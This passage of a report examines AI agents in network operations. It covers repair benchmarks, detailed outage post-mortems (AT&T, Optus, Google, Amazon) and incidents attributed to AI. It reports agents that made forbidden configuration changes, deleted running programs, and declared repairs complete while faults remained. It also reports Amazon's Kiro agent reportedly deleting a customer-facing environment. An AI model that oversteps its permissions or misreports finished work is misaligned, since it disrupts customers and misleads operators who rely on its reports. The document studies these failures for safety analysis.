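A repair can leave a network healthy but cut customers off along the way, so *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark first called NetPress, scores correctness and safety separately. A repair is correct if the network is healthy after the agent's last action. It is safe only if the network respects the operator's constraints, such as keeping working connections up, after every action. In the example with 40 base stations, fixing one station by restarting the shared router would be correct but not safe, because the other 39 lose service during the restart.

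Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, which date from 2024, so the scores are out of date. The paper's overview gives 44% for correctness and 35% for safety, and average correctness on large, realistic sets of tasks was between 13% and 38%. Some agents readily made unsafe changes, while others failed to act even when a safe repair existed. In one routing task, an agent assigned wrong addresses and broke working connections. In a cloud task, another agent deleted a running program, which immediately interrupted service.

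In the tests reported in *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, September 2026), no AI agent damaged another customer's service, even when faults were injected. The researchers emulated a network that already carried many customers' services, asked agents to make changes and then checked whether the existing services still worked. One agent typed raw commands. Another submitted a structured request to software that checked it, applied it to all the devices and undid it if something failed. When the task was to add, move and remove sites for a customer with 25 sites, the agent typing raw commands failed all six times and the agent using structured requests succeeded all six times.

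Bracciale and colleagues say this is because the agents abandoned tasks they couldn't complete, and because the network kept separate routing tables for each customer, so a mistake in one couldn't spread to the others. They expect damage to be more likely where customers share something, such as a set of firewall rules. A half-finished change could still harm the customer who asked for it.

The tests were also small. Taken together, the 88 runs in the paper's results tables are still consistent with damage in up to 3.4% of runs, by the rule of thumb used earlier for rare failures. The paper's goal for live use is damage in about one run in 100,000, and it would take roughly 300,000 runs without damage to support that figure.

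The newest models had more trouble in Fu and colleagues' own tests, published in October 2026. The tests used business and messaging applications in the cloud, not telecom networks, but the repair task is similar. Each agent had an hour to repair a running application while simulated users kept sending requests. A repair passed only if service recovered and stayed within normal limits, the fix survived a restart or a repeat of the fault's trigger, no protected data changed, and the agent touched only what the task allowed.

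The best configuration passed 64.3% of the time. Averaged over all reasoning effort levels, GPT-6 Astra passed 59%, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 44%. Across all ten models, the agents changed a forbidden setting in 448 of 3,000 trials (15%). In most of those cases, the setting was in a different part of the system from the fault. On a shared network, a forbidden change might affect customers who had no problem before, though it doesn't always harm users.

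In 1,638 trials, the agent carried out every step of the reference solution, but 672 of these trials still failed. About half of them failed only because the agent declared the job finished before service had recovered. Sometimes a queue was still draining or earlier damage remained. Nearly all the rest failed a safety check, often because the agent kept making changes. In 38 cases, for instance, it corrected a limit on database connections and then raised it past the permitted maximum.

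Agents also overlooked remaining faults. On tasks with several faults, 595 trials ended with only part of the reference repair in place, and in 549 of them the agent declared the work complete. For the eight models with five reasoning effort settings, raising the effort from lowest to highest increased the pass rate only from 39.2% to 43.8%, while the cost per trial more than doubled.

### What the scores leave out

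The test networks are much smaller than an operator's. Bracciale and colleagues estimate that a production backbone or data centre has between 100,000 and a million configuration items and up to about 100 kinds of service. Their test network has around 25 nodes and about ten kinds of service. In NIKA, agents detected faults about equally well on average in networks of 11, 27 and 101 nodes, but were worse at finding the location and cause in larger networks. On a national network, an agent might therefore detect a fault reliably but repair the wrong device.

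Operators also rarely have every measurement they want, especially during an outage. Yan and colleagues tested models on 19 tasks in which the command that would have directly revealed the fault was unavailable. GPT-5.5 solved 37% of them, compared with 74% when it had direct evidence. Sonnet 5.5 solved 74% both ways, so not every model has this weakness, though 19 tasks are too few to rank the models. Bracciale and colleagues cite OperAID, a test on an emulated 5G core in which an agent's success rate rose from 11% to 61% when it was given more tools for observing the network.

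Benchmarks can contain only faults that somebody thought of. CTBench has 17 kinds of root cause, and five of FaulT-Bench's eight networks come from publicly available training labs, which a model may have seen during training. Zhou and colleagues generate new tasks for each test to avoid this, and used the same method to study distribution shift. They trained a small model on medium-difficulty tasks in planning data-centre capacity. It solved all the new tasks of that difficulty but failed on harder ones. A model trained on all three difficulty levels scored above 96% on each, but the harder tasks were then familiar. None of these tests measures how an agent would respond to a kind of fault its designers had never seen.

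Few benchmarks include engineers' scores for comparison. In CTBench, engineers took 40 to 60 minutes per task and identified 81% of root causes correctly, so requiring a perfect agent would set a higher standard than operators now meet. The 81% is a rough figure because only one engineer answered each task. The nearest comparison for safe repair is DBA-Bench, a July 2026 database test cited by Fu and colleagues, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults and the best automated system 17.9%.

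General-purpose agents may also do worse than a system built for one operator. Wang and colleagues cite BiAn, which Alibaba Cloud uses to help its engineers locate faults. It identified the faulty device in 95.5% of 357 incidents. That task is narrower than finding a cause or making a repair, and the incidents aren't public, so other researchers can't run their agents on them. NIKA doesn't yet score repairs. Wang and colleagues plan to add this and to check each proposed repair on a model of the network before the agent applies it.

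## Outage reports: when automatic protection or recovery made things worse

Outage reports show how far a wrong decision spreads in a live network with millions of customers and how long engineers need to undo it, which tests on emulated networks can't show. Four unusually detailed accounts cover outages at the American operator AT&T in 2024, the Australian operator Optus in 2023, and the cloud businesses of Google in 2019 and Amazon in 2025. Google and Amazon aren't telecom operators, but they run large networks and automate them in similar ways. In all four outages, software meant to protect the network or keep it running cut off customers or delayed their reconnection.

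None of these reports blames a learned model. They describe failures of conventional automation, made worse in most cases by human error.

### AT&T: a protective shutdown across the country

At 2:42 am Central time on 22 February 2024, an AT&T Mobility employee connected a new network element (a piece of core equipment) to the network during routine maintenance. Three minutes later, all of the company's customers in the country lost voice service and 5G data. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, investigated the outage and published its report, *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage*, that July.

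One employee had configured the element wrongly. AT&T's procedures required a colleague to review the configuration, but nobody did, and no control stopped another employee from loading it. The next element along the path lacked a setting that would have contained the error, so it passed the faulty traffic further into the network. This triggered an automatic response called Protection Mode, which disconnected the towers and switches from the systems that process voice and 5G data.

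The shutdown made sense as a local response because a fault was moving towards systems that every customer shares, and cutting connections is a quick way to stop it. Protection Mode may have prevented something worse, but the FCC gives no estimate of what would have happened without it. Because of the shutdown, one wrongly configured element disconnected more than 125 million devices.

Engineers took almost two hours to remove the element and reverse the change. All the disconnected devices then tried to register with the network at once. Registering 125 million devices within an hour would take about 35,000 registrations per second, and the requests far exceeded what AT&T's systems could handle. Engineers gave priority to FirstNet, the network for police, fire and ambulance services, and restored its equipment by 5:00 am. Most other customers had service again by early morning, but congestion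 kept some phones off the network for hours while engineers blocked access to overloaded systems and rebooted equipment. Registrations returned to normal at 12:30 pm, but some emergency calls were still failing in the afternoon.

The overload continued after its cause was gone, as in a metastable failure. But the FCC does not report how many of the requests were retries, so the overload may have lasted simply because the queue was very long.

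The outage blocked more than 92 million voice calls and more than 25,000 calls to 911. A phone that can't register usually switches to SOS mode, in which it can make emergency calls over any operator's network. This worked for phones that found another operator's tower, but not for those that attached to an AT&T tower, which was still transmitting but had no voice service.

Within 48 hours, AT&T had scanned its network for other elements without the missing setting and added it to them. The company also changed its procedures so that maintenance can't begin until someone confirms the required reviews are done. The FCC found that larger registration systems would have shortened the outage, but the corrective actions it lists don't specifically include enlarging them.

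### Optus: ninety routers with the same safety limit

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which blocks of internet addresses they can reach. A router has room for only so many blocks, so engineers can limit how many it accepts from a neighbour. Siddiqui explains in *Optus Outage Exposes Australia's Internet Resilience* that all major makes of router close the connection by default when a neighbour goes over the limit. The connection stays closed until an engineer resets it by hand. The limit protects a router from being overloaded when a neighbour sends far too many addresses by mistake.

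Optus's parent company, Singtel, runs an internet exchange through which Optus receives routing information. In the early hours of 8 November 2023, Singtel was upgrading software at one of the exchange's North American sites, so the usual link was out of service. The alternative link was also being upgraded, according to iTnews' *Optus had not contemplated an outage as big as November 8*, and the routing information came through another link with a different configuration. Many more addresses than usual then spread through Optus's network. At 4:05 am about 90 routers across Australia went over their limits and disconnected themselves from the core.

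Shutting down is a sensible reaction for a single router, because if one of 90 routers leaves the network, the others can usually take over its traffic. But Optus's routers all used the manufacturer's default limits and received the same flood of addresses, so the backup routers shut down along with the rest.

Suppose a router and its backup each fail one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same day about once in a million days. But if the failures share a cause, such as a message that can shut down both routers, the routers can fail together on any day that message arrives.

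Optus had planned for independent failures. Parliament of Australia's *Risk and resiliency*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report, describes at least three fibre routes between major cities and 42 regular tests of the network's backup arrangements. The company finished its latest major review of the network's design in October 2023, the month before the outage, but none of its reviews had identified the risk that all the routers would shut down at once. The chief executive, Kelly Bayer Rosmarin, told senators that her team had not known about the failsafe.

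Optus first pointed to routing changes that followed a software upgrade, and Singtel replied that its upgrade was not the root cause. Cisco, which made the routers, said they had "performed as configured". Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage* records Optus's eventual position that the upgrade triggered the outage and the routers' configuration was the root cause. The three companies' statements are compatible, though each company had an interest in drawing attention to someone else's part. Optus's account still doesn't explain why the upgrade released so many addresses.

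Finding the problem took over six hours. iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings*, citing the company's submission to the Senate, reports that engineers pursued six theories at once, including a cyberattack and a fault in the system that authenticates customers. They also suspected Optus's maintenance work from that night and reversed it, with no effect. Router alerts about address counts above the threshold were the useful clue. At 10:21 am, engineers found that resetting the routing connections restored service.

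Staff then had to reboot around 100 devices at 14 locations by hand, according to Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*. They let traffic back onto the mobile core gradually to avoid a registration surge like the one AT&T faced three months later. By 4:00 pm, 99% of customers had service again. A government review later recommended that operators be able to reach their network management tools remotely when the core is down, which suggests that not having this access was a problem.

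The outage affected an estimated 10.2 million subscribers and 400,000 small businesses. Melbourne's trains stopped for an hour because drivers couldn't talk to the control centre. Optus at first told the Senate that 229 calls to the emergency number, Triple Zero, had failed, then raised the figure to at least 2,697 in January 2024. The regulator, ACMA, eventually found that 2,145 people had been unable to reach the service (*Optus pays $12 million penalty for Triple Zero outage*, 2024).

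Many of those calls probably failed because an automatic shutdown was incomplete. Optus's 4G and 5G masts switched themselves off when they lost their connection to the core, but parts of the older 3G network stayed on the air. Phones nearby detected a 3G signal and did not look for another operator, although the 3G masts could not carry the call. Optus gave this explanation, and the parliamentary report says expert advice to the government's review supported it. The emergency calls lost at AT&T's towers had a similar cause. In both cases, callers would have been better off if the masts without a working core had shut down.

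Optus has since reconfigured its network to stop large routing changes from spreading. The Australian Government (2024) agreed to make operators switch off masts that lose their connection to the core network and test the whole emergency-call system every six months. Optus subsidiaries paid penalties of more than A$12 million. ACMA (2026) has taken Optus Mobile to court over a separate emergency-call failure in September 2025.

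### Google: maintenance in one place, an outage in several

In Google's data centres, cluster management software assigns programs to machines. When a machine needs maintenance, the software moves its programs elsewhere or stops them and restarts them afterwards. In 2019 the programs that controlled Google's own network ran under this software too. Each location had several copies of them, managed by separate instances of the software, so that losing one copy would do no harm.

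Google Cloud (2019) attributes the outage of 2 June to a combination of two misconfigurations, which it describes as normally harmless, and a software bug. Engineers had configured the network control programs to stop during maintenance and had marked the managers that ran these programs as eligible for a rare type of maintenance. The bug let the maintenance software stop several clusters at once, even in different cities.

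Maintenance began at one location at 11:45 am Pacific time. The software listed the clusters to stop there, but some of them also ran network control programs in other places, and the software stopped them everywhere. Its settings allowed it to stop every program on the list, and nothing checked whether any copy would be left to control the network.

Google had designed the network to fail static, and for several minutes it ran normally on its last settings. It then withdrew the BGP routes between some of the affected locations, which removed much of its capacity even though the links were presumably still working. The time limit on keeping the old routes was far too short for anyone to find the fault, though some limit is reasonable because old routes become less accurate as traffic and equipment change.

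| Time on 2 June 2019 (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:45 am | Maintenance software begins stopping network control programs |
| 11:47 to 11:49 am | Customers begin to notice problems |
| 1:01 pm | Engineers have found the cause and halt the software |
| 2:03 pm | They begin sending out a rebuilt configuration |
| 3:19 pm | Network capacity starts to return |
| 4:10 pm | Full service resumes |

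Monitoring alerted engineers within two minutes, but their diagnostic tools had to compete with customers' traffic on the congested network. Some engineers travelled to secure sites built for emergencies, and the team lowered the priority of less important traffic to make room. After halting the software, they found that stopping every copy of the control programs in several locations had also erased configuration data, which they had to rebuild and redistribute. In three regions, the software controlling customers' private connections had entered a fail-safe state to prevent wrong changes. Engineers had to take it out of that state before those connections recovered at 4:30 pm.

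Computing services in four regions of North and South America were unreachable during the outage. In one eastern US region that stayed reachable, packet loss was as high as 33% at first. European and Asian regions had no congestion of their own. Google Cloud dates some of the packet loss from 11:38 am, seven minutes before the outage's stated start, and doesn't explain the difference.

Google switched off the maintenance software until it had safeguards against stopping programs in several locations at once. Google also planned to make the cluster managers reject such requests from any source. It planned to save each location's configuration, which should make recovery about ten times faster, and to let the network run longer without its controller.

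### Amazon: an empty address record and working servers out of service

Programs find each other on the internet through the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory that turns a name into numerical addresses. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, uses automation to maintain hundreds of thousands of DNS records for its database service DynamoDB. A program called the Planner regularly draws up a plan of which load balancers should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently in separate groups of data centres and write the plans into the directory. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two of the copies interfered with each other late on 19 October 2025:

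1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began updating records, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every record.
3. The delayed Enactor reached the main record for the Northern Virginia region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, and that check was now out of date.
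4. The second Enactor ran its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. This removed the old plan that was now in use.

At 11:48 pm Pacific time, the record lost all its addresses, and programs could no longer find the database. Deleting the active plan also left every Enactor unable to apply another, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

Each step was reasonable on its own. Checking a plan's age normally prevents an old plan from replacing a new one, and old plans need to be deleted. Amazon used several Enactors so that updates would continue if one failed, but this race could not have happened with only one. The third step involved the same mistake as the traffic-engineering example, where a fibre fault cut a route's capacity after the controller had measured it.

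Engineers restored the DNS records by 2:25 am, but the outage lasted for almost twelve more hours. AWS's management software needs a current "lease" on a physical machine before it can start new virtual servers there. Renewing a lease depends on the database, so many leases had expired. The software had so many to renew at once that new ones expired before it finished, which added to the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse, and had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 am engineers limited incoming requests and began restarting the management software, which emptied its queues. All the leases were in place by 5:28 am.

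The next backlog affected the load balancers. New virtual servers were starting faster than another system could send out their network settings. The load balancers' health-checking software tested servers that didn't have their settings yet and sometimes recorded a failure although the equipment was working. It removed these servers from service, put them back after the next successful check, and removed them again. The constant switching overloaded and delayed the health checks, which triggered a larger automatic response that took capacity in whole groups of data centres out of service. Applications had connection errors if the remaining capacity was too small for their traffic.

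Monitoring detected the load-balancer problem at 6:52 am. At 9:36 am engineers turned off a safety feature that automatically removed data-centre groups and let all the working equipment back in, which ended the connection errors. They turned the feature on again at 2:09 pm.

Other automatic repairs made the outage worse. The data-warehouse service Redshift replaces machines whose credentials expire, but no replacements could start, so some customers' databases were unavailable until the early hours of 21 October. The customer support site moved to another region as planned but then locked out legitimate customers. It was designed to bypass an account-checking system if that system stopped responding, but during the outage the system returned invalid data instead.

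*AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network measurement company ThousandEyes, lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the services affected. The outage also disrupted phone calls to businesses that use Amazon's call-centre product, and callers heard busy tones or silence.

Amazon disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the race condition and added protection against incorrect plans. It is also limiting how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail, and building tests for the recovery process that collapsed. It will also limit incoming work based on queue length.

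### What the outages have in common

In all the outages except Optus's, removing the trigger or correcting the original error took much less time than the rest of the recovery.

| Outage | Original fault corrected, or fix found, after | Service largely or fully restored after |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 2024 | almost 2 hours | more than 12 hours |
| Optus, 2023 | 6 hours 16 minutes | about 12 hours |
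| Google, 2019 | 1 hour 16 minutes | 4 hours 25 minutes |
| Amazon, 2025 | 2 hours 37 minutes | 14 hours 32 minutes |

For Google, the first figure is the time until engineers halted the maintenance software, and for Amazon it is the time until they restored the DNS records. The comparison is rough because the companies measured recovery differently, but it suggests that operators must be able to restart a large network under a heavy load of waiting requests, as well as prevent wrong decisions.

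The automatic actions did so much harm partly because they took effect in many places at once. Each Optus router applied a limit that was safe if only a few routers reached it. Google's maintenance software could safely stop one copy of a control program, but not every copy. In both networks, the same decision applied to the backup equipment and the equipment it was supposed to replace. AT&T's Protection Mode was instead a single response covering the whole network, with no smaller step that might have isolated only the faulty element.

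Automation also acted on information that was wrong, out of date or incomplete. Amazon's delayed Enactor relied on an old check, and the company's load balancers used health checks that recorded failures in working equipment. Missing information is usually easier to handle than wrong information. The designers of Amazon's support site had prepared for a system that didn't respond, but not for one that returned bad data. Optus's routers, by contrast, presumably had an accurate count of addresses. The mistake there was to treat a high count as a reason for every router to disconnect.

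Recovery was slow partly because it relied on the systems that had failed. Google's engineers needed the congested network for their diagnostic tools, and Amazon had to repair internal tools before it could make further progress. AT&T's registration systems were intact but could not handle every customer reconnecting at once.

These cases can't show whether automatic protection does more harm than good, because a router that prevents an outage by disconnecting itself rarely gets a public report. They therefore don't justify removing that protection. In Australia, automatically switching off every mast that had lost its connection to the core network would probably have let more emergency calls through.

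The evidence is also limited because Google and Amazon wrote their own reports, which outsiders can only partly check. By contrast, the FCC reviewed AT&T's records and interviewed its staff, and Australian senators questioned Optus in public. Even the FCC doesn't say exactly what conditions trigger Protection Mode, although nothing in its findings suggests that it uses a trained model.

### Which lessons apply to learned controllers

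Limits on the size of an action apply to any controller. Google's cluster managers were to reject any request, whatever its source, to stop programs in several locations, so the same check would stop a bad request from a trained model. Amazon's limit on removing capacity also applies regardless of how the software chooses what to remove.

Optus's experience with identical settings suggests a similar risk for AI models. If an operator installs one trained model at 90 sites and the same unfamiliar input reaches all of them, every copy will make the same mistake. Training a different model for each site would make this less likely, but the models' decisions could conflict. Devraj and colleagues found that even conventional controllers with the same goal can overload links when their measurements differ slightly.

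A learned controller would also have received Amazon's misleading health checks. It could learn that a server whose status changes every few minutes is probably working, but only if its training included such cases. Such events are rare, so a model trained on ordinary days would have seen few or none. Engineers can write the same precaution as a rule without waiting for examples.

When a network restarts, a hundred million phones will overload its registration systems whether a script, an engineer or a model disconnected them. Language-model agents might shorten the diagnosis, which at Optus involved six hours of competing theories. But an agent needs to read logs and run commands, and during a large outage it may not be able to reach the equipment. In the CTBench tests, one of the leading models solved half as many faults when the most direct evidence was missing.

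Learned controllers differ most from conventional automation in how they can be repaired after an outage. Amazon's engineers could reconstruct the race condition step by step and identify the check that had gone out of date. AT&T could search its whole network for a missing setting in two days. An operator that had saved a learned controller's inputs and exact version could replay the harmful decision and confirm that the model made it, but the replay wouldn't explain the decision or identify other inputs that would cause the same mistake. Retraining on the event might correct that case but change the model's behaviour elsewhere. A search for bad cases, like the one LENS performs on traffic-engineering models, could find more of them but couldn't prove that none were left.

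Readable rules did less to prevent the outages. Optus's engineers could have looked up the default limit on their routers, but they didn't know it mattered. Amazon's own staff maintained the software that contained the race condition, but they found it only after it had caused an outage. Rules may therefore have a smaller advantage over trained models in preventing failures than it seems, because engineers inspect a rule only if they think to.

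Reversing a recent change may also be less useful with a learned controller. AT&T's outage began three minutes after an employee connected the new element, and removing it was the right first step. But a model can start making bad decisions without any change to the network, because customers' traffic has moved away from its training data. If engineers then treated their latest maintenance as the likely cause, they could lose time, as Optus did, while the model kept sending traffic to the wrong place.

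## Outages attributed to AI and what official records show

Press reports and officials have linked AI to several outages since the end of 2025. The public accounts are much less detailed than the FCC's report on AT&T, and the companies usually give another cause. Determining whether AI was responsible requires evidence that operators rarely publish.

### What would show that AI caused an outage

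A strong case would need three things:

- a log showing that a trained model or a language-model agent made a particular decision, with the model's version and the data it received;
- a chain of events leading from that decision to the loss of service;
- a reason to think that the operator's usual method, whether a hand-written rule or an engineer, would have avoided the harm.

In the earlier example with two routes between cities, the controller overloads the southern route because its measurements are out of date. If that controller were a trained model, the logs would record its decision, and that decision would be the direct cause of the lost traffic. But going back to a conventional optimiser would not help, because the optimiser would have chosen the same load. If the model had instead missed a regular weekday evening peak, even a simple rule based on last week's traffic would have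 done better.

An operator that saved the model's inputs can make this comparison by running them through the old software. The comparison is harder when an AI agent has replaced an engineer, because nobody can reproduce what the engineer would have done.

An event can meet the definition of an AI failure without the comparison, which shows only whether the choice of AI made the difference.

### Amazon's coding agent

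In mid-December 2025, two months after its large outage in Northern Virginia, Amazon Web Services had a much smaller one that the press attributed to AI. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system used by customers. According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's report, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

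Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also calls it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved" and says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*.

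These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon did not say in its published reply whether Kiro chose the deletion. Employees said AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them, according to a repost of the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. The engineer didn't need a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". An agent could therefore have made a bad choice that tighter permissions would have blocked.

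The logs that could settle this are not public. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, so the evidence that Kiro decided to delete the system comes from four unnamed people. If they are right, the deletion explains the outage, because a deleted system is unavailable until someone rebuilds it.

It is less clear how the agent compares with the usual method, in which a second person reviews an engineer's change. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the system by hand, but an engineer might not have done so. A reviewer might have stopped the deletion, whoever proposed it. AT&T's 2024 outage also followed a skipped review. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which should catch mistakes by both engineers and agents.

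If Kiro did delete the environment, the event was an AI failure even if Amazon's explanation is correct, because giving an agent too much access is a deployment fault. It was not a network control failure, because Cost Explorer carries no traffic.

The newspaper also reported a second AI-related disruption. Amazon first said it did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that job cuts were also suspected inside the company, where several engineers blamed them for a rise in incidents that need a rapid response.

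### Verizon's "software issue"

A much larger outage hit the mobile network of the American operator Verizon on 14 January 2026. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Information* (2026) describes an outage of at least ten hours that affected millions of customers. Many could not make calls or send texts, and many phones reportedly switched to SOS mode.

Verizon has explained the outage only briefly in public. "This was a software issue," it said in a statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon Says Major Outage Caused by ‘Software Issue’* (2026), adding that it was conducting a full review and had no indication of a cybersecurity problem. It had already offered affected customers a $20 credit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Verizon Issues $20 Credits to Customers Affected by Outage* (2026). Two days after the outage, the House Committee on Homeland Security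 complained in its *Letter to Verizon* (2026) that the company had not sufficiently explained the cause, and asked for a briefing.

The FCC issued its notice on 28 January, asking the public how the outage affected people, businesses and emergency calls, and how well Verizon communicated. Answers were due by 16 March. The notice contains no findings and no questions about the cause. An inquiry like the FCC's earlier one into AT&T could establish whether a trained model was involved in Verizon's outage.

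"Software issue" could describe a bug in hand-written code, a faulty update, a wrong setting or a bad decision by a trained model. Verizon's statement is therefore not evidence for or against an AI failure.

### The US outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several large American organisations had outages within about a week. Bank customers lost access to their accounts, Outlook users lost access to their email, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped take-offs nationwide for longer than at any time since September 2001. The Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, suggested that AI systems that can write and change code could be contributing. Walker (2026) collected the organisations' own explanations in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*.

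| Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | an internal software bug that delayed transactions involving other banks |
| United Airlines | a technology problem |
| FAA | a flood of network traffic that destabilised older equipment |
| Microsoft | a months-old bug, increased traffic and reduced server capacity |

None of these explanations includes an AI decision. eNCA's *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026), an AFP story, reports that almost all the outages came from routine maintenance or software bugs. Microsoft's servers were overwhelmed during recovery, much like the overloads described in the section on theory. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that such cascading failures have happened for decades and have nothing to do with AI writing code.

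The cluster was also less unusual than it looked. The website Downdetector received nearly 6 million problem reports from US users in the week to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. But there were only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five.

AI probably played an indirect part in some of the cases. AI models now find security flaws very quickly, and companies rush to fix them before attackers can use them. In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's office said that botched patches were linked to the bank outages and to an outage of an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said that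 teams don't always have time to test every update fully. A hurried patch could have introduced Chase's "internal software bug", but the bank didn't mention a patch when it gave that cause.

More patches can mean more outages even if each patch is as good as before. Suppose one patch in 1,000 causes an outage. A company that goes from installing 100 patches a month to 1,000 can expect an outage about every month instead of every ten months. If it also cuts testing to keep up, a larger share of patches will cause outages.

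These outages were not AI failures if the AI found real flaws and people wrote and approved the faulty fixes. They would count as AI failures if an AI tool wrote a harmful patch, or if it exaggerated a flaw and this led staff to skip their tests. Forlini notes that it is unclear what information the tools gave the people who approved the changes. Slower discovery would probably have meant fewer outages that week, but would also have left the flaws open to attackers for longer. Steinhauer compares patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse.

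None of the organisations named in these accounts is a telecom operator. But operators also install software updates, and European telecom users already lose more hours of service to faulty updates than to any other technical cause.

### European statistics by cause

In the European Union, telecom operators report significant incidents to national regulators, which send yearly summaries to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) counts 188 incidents, the most in any year since the series began in 2012. It measures harm in user hours, the number of users affected multiplied by the length of the incident. The last column of the table gives user hours per incident.

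| Root cause, 2024 | Incidents | User hours lost (millions) | Millions per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | 113 (60%) | 548 | 4.8 |
| Human error | 35 (19%) | 402 | 11.5 |
| Natural phenomena | 25 (13%) | 605 | 24.2 |
| Malicious action | 15 (8%) | 184 | 12.3 |

About nine-tenths of the lost user hours had no malicious cause. Faulty software changes and updates accounted for 29 incidents and about 524 million lost user hours, or 30% of the total. Cable cuts accounted for more incidents (41) but fewer lost hours (331 million). An incident can have several technical causes, so the same hours may be counted under more than one.

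Total losses fell from 3,906 million user hours in 2023 to 1,743 million in 2024. Losses from faulty software changes fell by about 2,200 million hours, slightly more than the whole decline, while losses from natural phenomena rose more than eightfold. Naydenov and colleagues suggest that networks may be becoming more resilient, but each year's total probably depends heavily on whether a few very large incidents occur that year. The totals would therefore be a poor way to detect any effect of AI.

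More recent figures are harder to compare because a new EU cybersecurity law, NIS2, replaced the telecom reporting rules in October 2024. For digital infrastructure, a sector that includes telecoms, ENISA's online data from June 2026 lists 409 incidents and 2,362 million user hours for 2024, and 240 incidents and 127 million user hours for 2025. The drop may reflect a change in reporting. Across all sectors, the root cause is "unknown" for 473 of the 1,954 reports from 2025, about a quarter.

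The categories would hide AI's role even if every report were complete. If a trained model overloads a link, the outage would probably count as a system failure. If an AI agent recommends a harmful repair and an engineer approves it, the regulator might record human error. If a flood cuts a cable and a learned controller then moves the traffic onto a link that can't carry it, the whole incident could be recorded as a natural phenomenon. A faulty new version of a model would count as a faulty software change, a category that ENISA's figures already split between system failure (183 million hours) and human error (341 million).

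Failures of conventional automation fall under the same headings as AI failures. If the share of system failures rose from 60% to 70%, analysts could not tell from the statistics whether learned controllers were the reason. ENISA could solve this without new categories. It already has a separate mark for failures by third parties, such as suppliers. Regulators applied that mark to 65 incidents in 2024, across all four root causes. A similar mark for AI would let analysts count the incidents involving AI under each root cause.

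### What AI incident databases contain

Several public databases collect AI incidents. Agarwal and Nene reviewed them and found little on telecoms or other critical infrastructure. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC rely on open submissions, and many of their entries concern social media or demographic bias. The OECD's monitor finds incidents by scanning news stories, so it misses failures that operators don't disclose.

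Reporting to these databases is voluntary. A small group of people and a few Western newspapers supply a disproportionate share of the entries. Developing countries barely appear, so the databases miss much of the experience of India, which has more than a billion telecom subscribers and is installing 5G unusually fast. The databases also use different definitions and formats, so they are difficult to combine. Many entries omit the root cause, the severity and the version of the AI system, so an analyst can't judge whether AI caused the incident or was merely in use at the time.

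The Kiro case interrupted only one billing tool in one region, but it became widely known because four people spoke to a newspaper. If a trained model gradually slowed mobile service in one region over several months, customers might complain, but few reporters would have reason to investigate. The number of telecom entries in such a database is therefore a poor estimate of how often AI fails in telecom networks.

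Agarwal and Nene list several reasons for operators not to report failures, including damage to reputation, legal liability and a shortage of trained staff. They think two of the usual obstacles to reporting are worse for AI, because opaque models make root causes harder to find and public attention makes companies more reluctant to admit an "AI failure".

### Which incidents operators must report

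Mandatory reporting could fill the gap, but existing rules mostly serve other purposes. India's telecom cybersecurity rules of 2024 require operators to report security incidents within six hours. The rules define one by its risk to telecom cybersecurity, so a network overload caused by a trained model's error may not qualify. The reporting duty in the country's data protection law applies only to breaches of personal data.

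An older set of Indian rules defines a "cyber incident" more broadly. Agarwal and Nene accept that this definition would cover a complete outage caused by AI, but it would not cover a model that gives some customers slower but working service. They also object that the rules focus on responding to individual events and do little to help the industry learn from a series of them.

The EU's AI Act does cover accidents. It sets reporting duties for high-risk AI systems, and a "serious incident" is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

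- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Telecom outages would rarely meet the "irreversible" requirement. AT&T, Optus, Google and Amazon all restored most or all of their service within 15 hours. If a trained model had caused the same outages, a regulator could reasonably have found that none was an irreversible disruption. The harm to people might still have qualified, because an outage indirectly leads to a death if someone dies after an emergency call fails.

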